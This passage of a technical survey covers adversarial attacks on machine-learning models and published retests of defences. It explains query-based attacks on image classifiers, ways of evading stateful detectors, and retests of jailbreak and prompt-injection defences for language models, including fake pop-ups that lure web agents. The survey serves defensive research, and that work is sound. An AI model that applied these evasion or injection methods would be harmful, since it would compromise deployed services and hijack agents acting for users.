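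An attacker can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. In the linear model from earlier, testing 50 random patterns, which takes 100 queries, would give the attacker the right sign for about 55% of the 3,072 values. Following the estimated signs would move the score by about 0.10, six times as far as random noise does. With 3,072 queries, half as many as the crude method needs, about 76% of the signs would be right and the score would move by about 0.50, roughly enough to hide the stop sign.

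Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong label they had chosen at random. The costs in the table assume $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives as the price of Google's image service.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
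|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

When the model returns only its top label and score, the attacker starts with a picture that already gets the wanted label and gradually blends in the original, keeping that label on top. If the model returns no score, the attacker adds random noise to the current picture many times and counts how often the model still returns the wanted label. The attacker uses this count in place of a score, but each count takes many queries.

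Ilyas and colleagues also made Google's commercial service give a wrong answer they had chosen, even though the service returned scores for only some labels and Google had not published a list of its labels.

### Cheaper searches and substitute models

In 2018, hiding the scores could make this kind of attack take more than 200 times as many queries. That advantage soon shrank. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright described a label-only attack that needs far fewer queries than earlier ones. It searches between a correctly labelled picture and a wrongly labelled one for the point where the label flips. It then sends slightly altered copies of the picture at that point and uses their labels to work out which direction to change the picture in. When Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested the attack on small CIFAR-10 pictures in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models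 Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), it took about 1,060 queries. That is about a sixth of what the crude method needs for one gradient, even with access to scores.

Attacks that use scores also came to need fewer queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. It picks a square patch of the picture at random, changes its values as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss rises. On ImageNet, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack when any wrong label counted as success. It sometimes beat white-box attacks, and gradient masking does not affect it.

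An attacker can also develop most of an attack on substitute models. In one experiment, Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on the same pictures as the target and never queried the target while computing the attack. Depending on the method, 59% or 74% of the altered pictures fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model, but only 19% produced the specific wrong label the attacker had chosen.

Combining substitute models with a few queries to the target works much better. An attack called BASES computes each altered picture on a group of substitutes and uses the target's answers to adjust how much weight each substitute gets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that BASES succeeded more than 95% of the time against undefended models, using fewer than five queries on average. Charging for queries or limiting them to a few hundred would not stop this attacker.

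### Hiding the defence

Some designers rely on attackers not knowing about the defence. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) proposed *DAFAR*, a system that rebuilds each picture from the features the model has extracted and rejects the picture if the two versions differ too much. They tested it mainly against a grey-box attacker who is unaware of the defence, arguing that "confidentiality and product packaging" make the full details hard to obtain. DAFAR detected every handwritten digit altered with the fast gradient sign method and wrongly flagged 0.16% of ordinary digits.

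That attacker didn't try to keep the rebuilt picture close to the original, so the result holds only while the defence stays secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, and packaging didn't protect Cylance's malware detector. A hosted service can keep its code more private, but an attacker can still learn something about the detector from each refusal.

Hiding whether the model has had adversarial training may be more useful. Djilani and colleagues found that an attacker does best with substitutes of the same kind as the target. Against an undefended model, the BASES attack succeeded 81% of the time with ordinary substitutes and 18% with robust ones. Against the most robust model in the study, it succeeded 1.26% of the time with ordinary substitutes and 12.55% with robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model the target is may therefore choose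 the wrong substitutes. But an attacker who can send even a few dozen queries could try both kinds and see which works.

A service can also return misleading scores. If it adds random noise, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that instead distorts the scores in a consistent direction, which averaging does not remove. The defence withstood two attacks designed to adapt to it. However, an attack that uses only the top label should be unaffected if the defence leaves that label unchanged.

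### Looking for runs of similar queries

A rate limit on queries does little to stop an attacker unless it is strict. In 2019 Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, an attacker could send 11,550 queries in under seven minutes and 2.7 million in 25 hours. A much lower limit would also restrict honest customers.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking at what the queries contain. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users seldom do. Their detector works as follows:

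1. A neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
2. The service stores these numbers for each account.
3. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures its average distance from the 50 most similar pictures that the account has already sent.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

A stateful defence remembers earlier queries. The threshold of one such detector was set so that it would flag 0.1% of the pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set if a user sent them in random order.

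In tests, label-only attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong answer could still succeed against the detector, but the attacker had to open a new account after every detection. NES triggered 6,377 detections on average before it succeeded, and an older attack that follows the boundary between two labels triggered 288.

The researchers then tried to beat their own detector by disguising the queries, which they called query blinding. For example, the attacker changes each picture's brightness so that the detector receives a different picture but the model's answer is still informative. The best disguise used a neural network trained to produce varied versions of a picture without changing its label. With it, detections fell to 97 and the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

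An attacker with one account could avoid detection by sending unrelated pictures until the service discarded the older queries. If the service kept the last 10,000 queries, the attack would cost about $1,500 instead of $20. If it kept every query for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year.

The attacker in these tests knows the detector's design but not the weights of the model or the encoder. An attacker could try to learn about the encoder by seeing which queries get an account closed, but the researchers estimated that each closure would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough this way. They also acknowledged that the detector cannot identify attacks prepared entirely on a substitute model.

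### How attackers learned from being rejected

Attackers can often open many accounts cheaply, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes short codes from overlapping stretches of the picture, and keeps 50 of these codes as a fingerprint. It rejects the query if too many of the codes match an earlier fingerprint. Blacklight caught most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it detected. Li and colleagues tried several ways to evade it, including a hypothetical attacker who gets a perfect gradient from each query, and concluded that it was highly robust.

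Three years later, Feng and colleagues beat this defence by learning from its rejections. Their attack first sends pairs of pictures that differ by varying amounts of noise, to estimate how far apart two queries must be for the service to accept both. It then runs an ordinary query attack, keeping its queries at least that far apart. If the service still rejects a query, the attack draws a replacement.

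Ordinary NES never succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted version succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, with an average of 1,540 queries, and every time on ImageNet, with an average of 10,551. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of the CIFAR-10 attack. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues reported was about $18, for a label-only attack on ImageNet.

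The attack did not require knowing which detector the service had, or whether it had one, so keeping Blacklight's design secret would not have stopped it.

They also found that the account-closing detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner had become much easier to get past. Newer attacks need so few queries that an attacker could spread them over 2 to 21 accounts. The attack that needed two accounts had an easier task than the 2019 attacks, because it used the model's scores and any wrong label counted as success. Like the 2019 attacks, HopSkipJump used only labels and had to produce a chosen one, and it needed 21 accounts. The two studies measured the size of the changes to inputs differently, so the fall from 97 accounts to 21 is only a rough comparison.

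Adjusting Blacklight helped little. Feng and colleagues lowered the similarity at which it rejects queries, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the share of harmless pictures it rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service with a million queries a day would reject 7,000 more customers' pictures each day. Returning random labels to suspected attackers would hide the rejections, but it could also give them a wrong answer on an unaltered picture.

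Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks stateful detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. This trade-off is worse for services that naturally receive similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example.

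Newer detectors look for other patterns. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) follows chains of related queries over time and reports better results than Blacklight, including against adaptive attacks. It is too early to rely on this method, because Blacklight's designers also reported strong results against adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes another way to evade Blacklight, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) evades it by adding randomness to a label-only attack.

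### Do white-box tests predict safety against weaker attackers?

Two large studies seem to give opposite answers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine recent defences. Their designers had already tested most of them with white-box attacks. The study's strongest attacker had the defended model's training pictures but not its weights. The attacker used the defended model to label the pictures, trained a substitute on those labels, and computed attacks on the substitute.

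On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence. A different set of seven gained less than 25 points on a set of clothing pictures. The best defence used several models that were each given a differently transformed version of the picture, and it rejected the input unless they all agreed. It raised accuracy by 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 17 points.

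These results show that passing a white-box test can be very weak evidence that a defence works. Mahmood and colleagues point to gradient masking as an explanation, since it does not necessarily stop an attack built on a substitute model. But many of the original tests were also weak. Other researchers had already used better white-box attacks to find serious flaws in four of the nine defences, and three of those four gained little in either of Mahmood and colleagues' main tests. More careful white-box tests would have predicted those results better.

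Djilani and colleagues took adversarially trained models that had done well on RobustBench, a public ranking based on a standard set of strong attacks called AutoAttack, and attacked them without using their weights. All the attacks used ImageNet pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best attack fooled an ordinary model 89.56% of the time but an adversarially trained model of the same design only 3.56% of the time. Allowing the two best attacks four times as many queries changed the results little.

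AutoAttack succeeded against that adversarially trained model 43.84% of the time, so the model had many errors within the budget. Attackers without the weights found few of them. For this model, secrecy and robustness together gave far more protection than the white-box result suggests. But part of that protection came from the attackers' poor choice of substitute models. Against the most robust model, BASES with robust substitutes succeeded about half as often as AutoAttack.

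Models that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against the weaker attackers too, but not always. The model ranked second against AutoAttack combined a robust model with an ordinary one. Against attackers who used ordinary substitutes, it did about as well as models near the bottom of the group, probably because the substitutes resembled its ordinary half.

The two studies also tested different things. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because designers can add it to almost any defence and it would have obscured what each defence contributed. They also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, reasoning that a little random noise may be enough to stop them. Djilani and colleagues tested 12 attacks, but only two queried the target, and both relied on substitutes. They did not test Square Attack or HopSkipJump, so their study provides little evidence about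 an attacker who has no good substitute but can send thousands of queries.

An earlier result suggests that such an attacker could do much better. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a CIFAR-10 model on attacked pictures computed on other models, as a defence against transfer attacks. Transfer attacks became largely ineffective, but the boundary-following attack still succeeded 95% of the time, with about 20,000 queries. This training isn't meant to withstand white-box attacks, so the models in *RobustBlack* should hold up better. AutoAttack uses the weights to find errors, and how much better the models hold up depends on how many of those errors a patient attacker could find without the weights.

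## What happened to defences when informed attackers tested them

The case for testing defences against the best-informed attacker depends heavily on retests, in which researchers attacked published defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Most of the defences failed. The attackers who broke image defences usually had the model's weights, while those who broke language-model defences mostly did not.

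### How a defence can hide its errors

Many early image defences failed because they relied on gradient masking, which hides a model's errors without removing them. For example, a defence might round each pixel value before it reaches the model. Suppose a model takes a single brightness value x, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and has a loss of four times the result. The loss is then a step function, which is flat except at the jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

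Suppose x is 0.52 and the attacker's budget is 0.10. The model rounds x to 0.5, which gives a loss of 2.0. Because the gradient is zero, neither the fast gradient sign method nor projected gradient descent moves x, however many steps the latter takes. The tester would record that the model withstood both attacks, but raising x to 0.56 would take it to the next rounding level, where the loss is 2.4.

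The attacker can get past this defence by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The slope is then 4, so the attack raises x by the full 0.10 to 0.62, which the model rounds to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real defence forwards to get the model's answer, and replaces it with a smooth substitute only when it works backwards to the gradient. If g is a defence that leaves a picture roughly unchanged, the substitute can simply be "no change", which gives

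∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. It also has to use the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was much weaker or failed completely.

### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues retested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences with proofs of robustness and one whose designers claimed only that it withstood attackers without the weights. Seven of the nine defences masked their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept roughly the accuracy their designers had reported.

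The table shows results for four of the broken defences, one of them in two versions.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains the model on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds each picture | Over 60% | 0% |
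| Random resizing and padding | Enlarges each picture and adds a border, both by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves each picture towards ones that a generative model finds more likely | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding is similar to the rounding example. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and small changes to the brightness usually leave those digits unchanged. Combining the encoding with adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy on the same pictures with the same budget. The designers had trained their model against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the model had learned to withstand only that weak attack.

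Random resizing defeats attacks prepared for one combination of image size and border when the defence uses another. Its designers tested attacks on a small set of fixed combinations and wrote that covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at random for each step of the attack and averaged the gradients. This is Expectation Over Transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with the defence's random changes replacing changes in viewpoint. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

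Another defence switched off parts of the network at random. Its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack that followed the gradient from a single random draw. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten draws at each step, accuracy fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to replace each handwritten digit with a similar one that the model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the digits the model can produce, so even a perfect version of the defence would let these through. The actual defence replaces digits imperfectly, which made some attacks fail, and the best attack succeeded 45% of the time.

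By 2020 many designers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 of these defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, which suggests that the designers' attacks had been too weak. But they chose the 13 to illustrate lessons about testing, so the result does not show what share of defences in general would have failed. The 2018 retest is better evidence of that share because it covered every defence at one conference that made the relevant claim.

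Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, conclude that later tests showed that most defences without proofs of robustness were flawed. The testers often used standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published, so the designers could have found those flaws themselves.

### Signs that the attack has failed

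In a table of results, a broken attack looks the same as a working defence. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that the attack is at fault:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Attacks without the weights do better than attacks with them. An attacker who has the weights should never do worse.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. It could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.
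- Random changes within the budget find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

The thermometer encoding paper already showed the second sign. It reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who had the model's weights, but attacks computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%.

Not every case shows these signs, and some of the signs are hard to use on language models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that an unlimited budget no longer guarantees an attack's success. A chatbot user can write anything, so the budget is already unlimited, yet the automated attacks available in 2025 often failed even against models with no defence. When one of those attacks fails against a defended model, the tester can't tell whether the defence stopped it or it would have failed anyway.

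### What video compression seemed to fix

Armory's baseline results for video show how a defence can look effective when the attack doesn't account for it. The defence compresses each video before the model classifies the action in it. On unattacked videos, accuracy is 92% or 93% whether or not the defence is used. The table gives accuracy on 100 attacked videos.

| Attack | Limit on the change | No defence | With compression |
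|---|---|---|---|
| Frame saliency | About 1 brightness level | 0% | 81% |
| Frame saliency | About 2 brightness levels | 0% | 47% |
| Frame saliency | About 4 brightness levels | 0% | 23% |
| Masked PGD | A patch covering 10% of the picture | 2% | 1% |
| Frame border | A border covering 10% of the picture | 0% | 3% |

In the first row, compression recovers about 88% of the lost accuracy (0.81 ÷ 0.92) by DARPA's main score, well above the 70% target for GARD's second phase. But Armory's team may have computed the attack on the undefended model, as it did for the overhead photographs. If so, the 81% is evidence only that compression removes changes that nobody designed to survive it.

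Armory's documentation does not specify whether the video attacks took the compression into account. Even if they did, the defence performs poorly in the other rows. When the attack is limited to four brightness levels, half the usual budget of eight, the defence recovers only 25% of the lost accuracy and misses even GARD's first target of 30%. It recovers almost none of the accuracy lost to a border or patch attack.

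Attacks on still images show that an attacker who knows about compression can plan for it. In the 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues bypassed JPEG compression, one of the input transformations tested, by computing gradients as if compression left the image unchanged. Researchers have since made attacks on video classifiers that also survive compression.

Sometimes a masked gradient prevents the test from running. For its simulated street scenes, Armory gives no defended result for the Adversarial Patch attack on ordinary colour images, because the attack needs gradients and Armory's JPEG software is not fully differentiable. The available results therefore show how the defence performs against Robust DPatch but not against Adversarial Patch, which is a much stronger attack.

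### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the model will read while working for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

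The retest allowed for attackers with the weights, attackers who saw the model's scores for possible outputs, and attackers who saw only its final text. All its attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some text, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and use them to propose new ones. What differs is how they produce new text:

- The gradient attack uses the weights to choose which word fragments to swap.
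- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks. For each task, that model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and after each attempt it received the defended system's output and a score.
- The search attack asks a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, using written comments and a score from a second model.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

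Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attacks they judged most likely to work against it. They checked the successes by hand because attacks can also fool automatic graders.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
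| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a test whose details are secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76–95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A designer who trains a model on a fixed set of attacks and then tests it on similar ones learns little about how it handles new attacks. Thermometer encoding had a similar problem, because its designers used the same weak attack for training and testing.

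Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of harmless text.

The success rates are not comparable between defences, because the tasks and attacks differed. They are also a poor guide to how often a single attempt would work. Each reinforcement-learning session was scored on the best of its five attempts, and the search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score and whether the detector had raised an alarm. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely get such feedback.

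On a selected set of tasks and defences, human competitors found a successful attack every time, while the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because only one of the hundreds of competitors had to succeed. Nasr and colleagues still advise designers not to rely on automated testing alone.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues said that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By 2025, language models could do some of the work. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the details of the MELON defence, it quickly found a way around it, though people still chose the attack and wrote the scoring rules.

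### Web agents and an attacker without the weights

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues automated more of the process in a November 2026 retest, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which used a less powerful attacker. They studied AI agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker can show a pop-up on a page the agent visits, for instance through an advertising slot. The pop-up looks like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button leads to a page or file the attacker controls. The link's destination is in the page's code and does not appear on screen.

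The attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but doesn't have its weights. A small open-weight language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives a plain description of the defence and rewrites the pop-up over up to ten rounds, using the defence's response to each version as feedback. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads the file, types into the fake sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence raises an alarm.

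Zhang and colleagues tested two agents, both also running on Qwen3-VL-8B. One works only from screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the buttons and links on the page. In the table, "fixed" means the original pop-ups, which nobody had adapted to a defence.

| Defence | Agent with page elements: fixed | Agent with page elements: adapted | Screenshot agent: fixed | Screenshot agent: adapted |
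|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defences failed even when the attacks were not adapted to them. Several can stop nearly all pop-ups that openly state a harmful task but did little against notices that looked harmless. Three of the detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages.

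SnapGuard did much better at first, but largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and many of the test pages had plain borders that made them look unusually simple. The attacker, who knew about the check and could change the page's background, then got past it most of the time.

Some of the improvement from adaptation must have come from making the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent, rather than from evading defences. Against two of the detectors that had raised no alarms, adaptation still increased success on the agent with page elements from 89.3% to about 96%.

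Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent. They measured the drop on unchanged pop-ups and did not report adapting the attack to the retrained detector. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason as the results that Nasr and colleagues had criticised.

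All the agents used fairly small models, the largest with 30 billion weights, so the results are a better guide to these defences than to how often an attack would succeed against the strongest commercial agents.

### A defence that failed when the attacker asked twice

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* retested antidistillation sampling, a defence against competitors who train a "student" model on another model's answers. The defence changes how the original model chooses each word fragment, favouring fragments predicted to make the student worse. It is also meant to keep the answers useful to customers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's own accuracy by about 20%.

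The defence's designers had assumed that an attacker would send each of 5,231 problems once and train a student model on the unedited answers. The altered answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting these before training required no extra queries and recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the defence's stronger settings, the deletions raised students' accuracy from below that of a student not trained on the answers to above it.

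An attacker can also send more queries. When the attacker sent twice as many, mainly to retry problems the model had got wrong, the student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. The paper argues that a realistic test must allow for these extra queries, because the defence also gives honest customers more wrong answers, so they retry too. There is little reason to assume an attacker would send fewer queries than they do.

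A further test gave the attacker control of slightly more of the input by letting them write the first words of the model's answer, as some services do. Starting every answer with the same ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With enough queries, the student came close to full recovery at all five settings. DeepSeek lets customers write these first words, but Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defence could protect one company's model much better than another's.

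### How much the attackers needed to know

The 2018 attacks on image defences depended heavily on the weights, because both the smooth substitute and the averaging over random draws are ways to get a usable gradient from the model. An attacker without the weights could still expose some of the weakness. Thermometer encoding fell from 80% to 67% without them, and to 30% in the retest, which used them. Mahmood and colleagues' later study also exposed weak defences without using the weights.

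Attackers did not always need to know about the defence. One of the nine methods in the 2018 retest, a detector of adversarial examples, missed pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker had computed them on the original classifier without knowing the detector existed. Secrecy may have helped another defence, which rebuilds pictures from small patches of other pictures. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know the exact rebuilding method.

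For language models, having the weights mattered much less. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for their reinforcement-learning attack, which does not use gradients. They broke the other 11 defences without a gradient attack.

The results for MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the planted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped about one in five of the informed attacker's successful attacks.

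In the web-agent study, adapting to the defence raised the average attack success rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. Knowledge of the defence accounts for only part of this increase, because the adaptive attacker also had up to ten tries and received feedback. The study did not test an attacker who had feedback but no description of the defence, so it can't separate their effects.

Attackers can get this feedback from an agent other than the victim's. Zhang and colleagues tuned pop-ups on one agent, then showed them to agents running on two other models with the same defences in place. On average, the pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, without any practice queries to the new agents. An attacker who can get a copy of the defence could therefore prepare in private, leaving the victim's system nothing to detect until the real attempt.

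## Which defences the assumption favours and which it leaves untested

Adversarial training and defences that come with a proof have resisted informed attackers better than other image defences. Both change how the model reaches its answer, and both aim to withstand someone who can set exact pixel values. The main public ranking of robust models also tests them against attackers with this ability. The ranking has made progress easy to measure, but a login, a signed camera feed or a human reviewer can't raise a model's score.

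### Training on attacked pictures

In symbols, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues solves this problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum over the weights θ is the defender's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a common recipe for CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255. One training step works like this:

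1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent, moving every value by 2/255 at each step.
3. Compute a loss that combines the model's results on the ordinary and attacked pictures, and adjust the weights to lower it.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step done this way takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. That is a little below the earlier estimate of 11 times, probably because the attack steps don't need a gradient for the weights.

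Training against a one-step attack takes much less compute, but it can fail suddenly and leave a model that withstands little except that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one of the strongest fast methods failed in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a small model reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much compute.

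Most of the recent gains have come from larger models and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial pictures to train a model that reached 73.71%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised their score from 71.31% to 74.97% with a larger model trained for five times as long. Based on their reported training speeds, the higher score took about 16 times as much computing time as the lower one.

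Bartoldson and colleagues also trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best model.

People may not do much better than 90% on these pictures either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy was 90.46%. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed what the original label said. Some had become recognisable examples of the wrong class. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result casts doubt on the usual reason for choosing a budget of 8/255, which is that changes that small should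 not alter the right answer.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies a picture by a vote over many noisy copies of it, and proves for each picture a limit on how far a small change can move that vote. An attacker who changes the original slightly also shifts every noisy copy slightly. If the change is small compared with the noise, the new copies cover nearly the same range as the old ones, so the vote can't move far.

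In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

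R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

In practice the system estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. It must also run the model many times for each answer. More noise increases R only if the model still recognises the noisy pictures.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented, but the radius is small. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount, the change reaches an ℓ2 norm of 0.64 when each value has moved about three brightness levels, compared with the usual budget of eight. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius allows each value to move less than half a level.

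### The standard test

Researchers compare most other defences by attacking them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking so that everyone would face the same attacks. The attacker has the full model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. The ranking uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

- The first is projected gradient descent with step sizes that adjust automatically.
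- The second is the same method with a different loss function, which doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores.
- The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
- The fourth is Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The tester doesn't need to tune anything, which removes one way designers had tested their own defences too gently.

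AutoAttack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. A proof gives a lower bound. Croce and colleagues chose to rank models by the upper bound because the lower bound is often far too pessimistic. RobustBench accepts models designed to be provably robust, but the size of the guarantee doesn't affect their rank.

### Progress since 2018

The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved. The 2018 figure comes from the retest by Athalye and colleagues, who used different attacks, so the first gap is approximate.

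| Year | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training in its original form | 47% |
| 2019 | Trained with extra unlabelled pictures | 59.5% |
| 2021 | Larger model, with extra data and altered copies of pictures | 66.6% |
| 2023 | Modified network trained with artificial pictures | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Larger network and more artificial pictures | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Adversarially trained network with an added filter | 75.3% |

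The last model was still the leader in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models in four of the ranking's categories with ordinary models. The model classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The ImageNet leader classifies 78.80% and 62.12% correctly. Both use *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in a model's internal features. This blocking also flattens the gradient where it acts, so adaptive attacks are an important check on the improvement.

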